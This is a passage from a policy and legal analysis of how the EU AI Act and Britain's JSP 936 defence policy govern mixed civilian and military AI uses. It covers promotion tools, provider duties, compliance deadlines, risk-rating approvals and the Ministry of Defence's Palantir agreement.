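The ministry might reply that choosing a battalion commander is itself a military purpose. The act doesn't define the phrase, and the argument has some force for combat posts but much less for a civilian accountant. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that lawmakers justified the exclusion partly by calling public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. That law is highly relevant to bombing but has almost nothing to do with an accountant's promotion. Moving the promotion tool to a classified network wouldn't help the ministry either, because the tool's purpose wouldn't change.

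### Promotion decisions and pay calculations

The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for uses listed in its Annex III. One of the annex's eight areas is employment, which includes hiring, promotion, dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list, but they are not binding and the final version may differ. According to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), the draft includes "decisions on promotion, remuneration or termination."

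A system that recommends who gets a raise would therefore be high-risk, but one that only calculates pay probably wouldn't. Software that multiplies a fixed daily rate by the number of days worked may not even count as AI, because the act's definition leaves out some automated systems. A language model that works out a housing allowance from a soldier's rank and address is a closer case, but it probably falls outside the employment category because it is applying a published rule, not assessing the soldier. This would be harder to argue if the ministry let the model settle disputed claims.

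Giving a human the final say doesn't change a system's classification. The European Commission requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a ministry can't use that oversight as a reason to call a system low-risk. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), tools may be high-risk if they materially influence employment decisions. This is stricter than the American test, under which a promotion board can argue that the AI's ranking wasn't the principal basis for its decision.

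Providers can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has finished, or checks for departures from past decisions. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. A tool that puts promotion files into a standard format might therefore qualify, but one that ranks officers would not.

Targeting software can also become part of a personnel system. Suppose an AI component on a targeting platform scores how well each analyst checks possible targets, and a second program uses those scores to rank the analysts for promotion. Under the draft guidelines, AI components count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. The scoring component would be part of the high-risk system, even if the ministry had bought the two programs separately. The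 component that finds targets could stay outside that system if it is separable.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. It also requires public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system.

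### Who becomes the provider

A ministry that buys an AI system is normally its "deployer" and has lighter duties than the provider. But under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A ministry that bought a chatbot to draft letters and then used it to rank officers could become the provider. It would then have to document how the chatbot works, although the vendor would know far more about that.

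The vendor may already be the provider of a high-risk system, depending on how it sold the chatbot. The European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the vendor presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The vendor's contracts, usage policy and advertising all count. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's own examples promote it.

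In Europe, unlike in the American disputes, an acceptable-use policy can help determine whether the vendor or the customer must meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. A vendor that sold an office assistant to a European ministry under an all-lawful-uses term would have trouble arguing that it had excluded the ranking of officers, so it would probably have to meet the requirements itself. If the vendor had clearly ruled out personnel decisions, a ministry that used the assistant for them anyway would take on those duties. Vendors that want to avoid the paperwork therefore have a reason to keep limits on use, at least for office work. That reason doesn't extend to targeting, because the act doesn't apply there.

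### Models that also have military customers

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI *systems*, and the act treats general-purpose models, such as the one inside a chatbot, separately. INNOQ's *Article 2* shows that the act applies to companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that sells one model to both banks and an army can't use the military sale to avoid the act's duties for general-purpose models.

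The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies with the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

These duties could reveal faults that would affect both a pay office and an intelligence cell, such as a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. They wouldn't require anyone to test whether the model recommends the right building as a target. The EU therefore comes close to checking each model once and then assessing its serious civilian uses separately, but it leaves out military uses.

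The law is less clear about a model that a company supplies only to armed forces. The EU AI Act's military exclusion doesn't mention models, but the first part of Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security, so the company would have a good argument that a purely military version is outside the act. It would still have to meet the act's duties for the commercial version.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

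The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The dates for high-risk systems in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Commission's draft guidelines, and the date for the new prohibitions comes from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

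| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Two new prohibited practices |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including employment |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A defense ministry has about a year before the rules on tools used in promotion decisions apply, and perhaps until 2030 for a tool it already uses. The rules on AI models already apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

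### One policy for all of British defense

Britain's rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). All ministry staff must follow it from the first idea for a system until they retire the system. It covers, for example, software that identifies objects in surveillance images, tools that develop military courses of action, logistics planning and language models for human resources.

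The policy leaves out search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low." The exemption for office tools therefore depends on what people produce with them. The policy doesn't apply when an officer uses Copilot to arrange a meeting, but it should apply if the officer asks the same software for ways to attack a bridge.

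JSP 936 has no list of prohibited uses. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, and that almost any concept could be acceptable if people keep meaningful control. Its teams must identify everyone a system affects, including staff, civilians and "targets of military action," and assess the effects on each group. A British team would therefore have to do the same kind of ethical assessment for a strike-planning tool as for a promotion tool. The American rules can require more documented safeguards for the promotion tool than for the strike-planning tool.

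Each use gets its own rating, which determines who must approve it.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organization concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

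Teams rate the risk that remains after they add safeguards, assuming the safeguards work. Suppose a tool that recommends strikes would be a critical risk without safeguards, but its team rates it moderate because an officer reviews every recommendation. The Army could then approve the tool without sending the proposal to higher officials. If the officer accepts nearly every recommendation within seconds, the rating is too low, and the officials who could have objected never saw the proposal.

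Teams must also refer novel and contentious uses of AI, and its use for "kinetic effects" (physical attacks), to the ministry's AI policy unit. However, the rule can be read as applying only when the rating is already high.

### Using a system for a new purpose

JSP 936 deals with reuse more directly than the American rules for ordinary government AI. Suppose the Army has a language model that summarizes personnel complaints, and an intelligence branch wants to use it for reports on enemy forces. If the change materially alters the risk, the team must repeat the ethical assessment and check again how people will control the system and who is accountable for it.

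Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have information about its assumptions, its known errors and the conditions it was designed for, which the ministry calls the "operational design domain." Because test results cover only limited conditions, testers must analyze any differences between the setting where the model performed well and the new one. If the model moves to another organization, that organization's responsible officer must understand and accept the risk.

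The requirements are less strict for older AI. Teams that repurpose it should follow the policy as far as possible, and must assess and manage the additional risk where they can't.

An organization may find it harder to recognize that a system's purpose has changed than to follow the rules that then apply. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives a hypothetical British example. A defense organization urgently buys "Raven Assist," which sorts sensor data for analysts. The supplier forbids its use for selecting or guiding lethal force. People first use it for analysis and training, then gradually rely on it closer to live missions. A contractor later connects it to an operational system. Eventually, the supplier learns that Raven Assist's output was one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone.

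The customer says a human made the decision, and the supplier says the use was too close to killing. Under JSP 936, someone should have reassessed the tool when the contractor connected it. But the analysis tool became a targeting tool gradually, without any single user having to decide on the change. The firm recommends technical measures such as access permissions and audit logs, because a phrase like "no lethal targeting" is hard to apply once a tool is part of a larger system.

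### The policy in practice

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the best public account of the policy's first year. It summarizes statements from the officers responsible for AI in the ministry's organizations. Seventeen organizations have such an officer, including the Army and Defence Business Services, which handles personnel and pay, so the same framework covers both the office and military sides of a mixed deployment.

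The ministry describes its progress as at a "formative stage." More than half of the organizations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few said they weren't yet using AI. The ministry says it manages risks at the lowest appropriate level to balance speed with safeguards. The officers' biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people, which matters because the policy relies so much on local judgment.

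The procedures described in the account are encouraging, but it gives outsiders little information about results. It doesn't give the number of uses at each risk level or describe a case in which someone refused approval. The ministry concluded that governance matched the amount of AI in use, but it relied on statements from the officers responsible for that governance.

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that outside researchers Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which JSP 936 is hard to apply, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI. The policy requires staff to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate," but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts don't yet make this a concrete requirement. The second part of the policy, a toolkit for rating ethical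 risk, isn't public, according to the website for *JSP 936* training cards.

After the ministry's account, the Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners in 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it promotes "model cards," short records that help teams track models and decide whether to reuse them. In March the center opened the AI Model Arena, where suppliers can test their models on defense tasks before a sale. Hogan Lovells points out that testing before a sale can't determine what happens once several groups depend on a tool.

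### The Palantir agreement

The Ministry of Defence's largest known commitment to a shared data platform is its agreement with Palantir, which built Maven. The ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) gives the price as £240.6 million for three years from April 2026. The software is meant to support "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" at different levels of classification, and to work with the Palantir systems used by NATO and other allies.

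The notice shows that the ministry bought one platform for decisions ranging from long-term strategy to live operations. It isn't proof of a mixed deployment, because it doesn't mention pay or personnel work. JSP 936 would require a separate rating for each AI use on that platform, but the ministry hasn't published any of these ratings.

According to the notice, the ministry will also review Palantir's performance every three months, checking whether the platform is available, how quickly the company resolves problems, whether it meets the needs of particular programs, and whether it keeps promises on matters such as jobs. None of these checks directly measures the accuracy of an AI's output. The full contract or the needs of individual programs may add such a test, so its absence from the notice is only weak evidence of a gap.

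The ministry awarded Palantir the contract without a competition. Luke Pollard, a defense minister, told Parliament that there was no viable alternative for technical reasons and that the ministry needed to stay compatible with its existing systems, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. Those systems came partly from a 2022 contract with the company. *Land and Expand*, by emptycity, compares the two contracts.

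Compatibility is a benefit, since changing platforms during an operation could be dangerous. But it also makes the ministry's own policy harder to follow. JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if its behavior goes beyond acceptable limits, and replacing a whole platform would probably be harder than replacing Claude was for the Pentagon. The ministry could still switch off one faulty tool on the platform if no other tools depended on it.

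### A legal boundary and an internal policy

The strongest objection to the European act is that it covers only the less dangerous half of a mixed deployment. A ministry must document a tool it uses to rank accountants, but the act sets no requirements for one it uses to rank military targets. The boundary between covered and excluded uses is also uncertain, and a single user of a general-purpose assistant can cross it several times in a morning. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier court rulings and that officials will struggle to separate national security from ordinary public security.

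Defenders of the AI Act's military exclusion can reply that EU countries never gave the Union control over their armed forces, and that the law of war still applies to every attack. These points explain why the EU left targeting out of the act but, as in the American case, not how to test the software. Each country would have to decide that itself, and nothing in the act prevents it from adopting an internal policy like Britain's for the excluded uses.

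Britain's policy has wider coverage, so a tool that moves from the personnel office to an intelligence branch stays under the same rules. But the Ministry of Defence writes the policy, rates the risks, grants the approvals and judges its own compliance. In the EU, national authorities can check a provider's claim that its promotion tool is low-risk, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's reading of the act. A British official who thinks a rating is too low can tell superiors, but JSP 936 gives no outside regulator the power to change the rating.

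The ministry's best answer is that outsiders couldn't judge most targeting software without access to secrets, and that ministers answer to Parliament for what the armed forces do. It also has an ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society, including critics, which had met ten times by October 2025. The panel gives advice but can't stop a project. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of a targeting tool, but it doesn't explain why the ministry hasn't published basic numbers. It could publish how many uses it has placed at each risk level, and how many it has refused, without identifying any of them.
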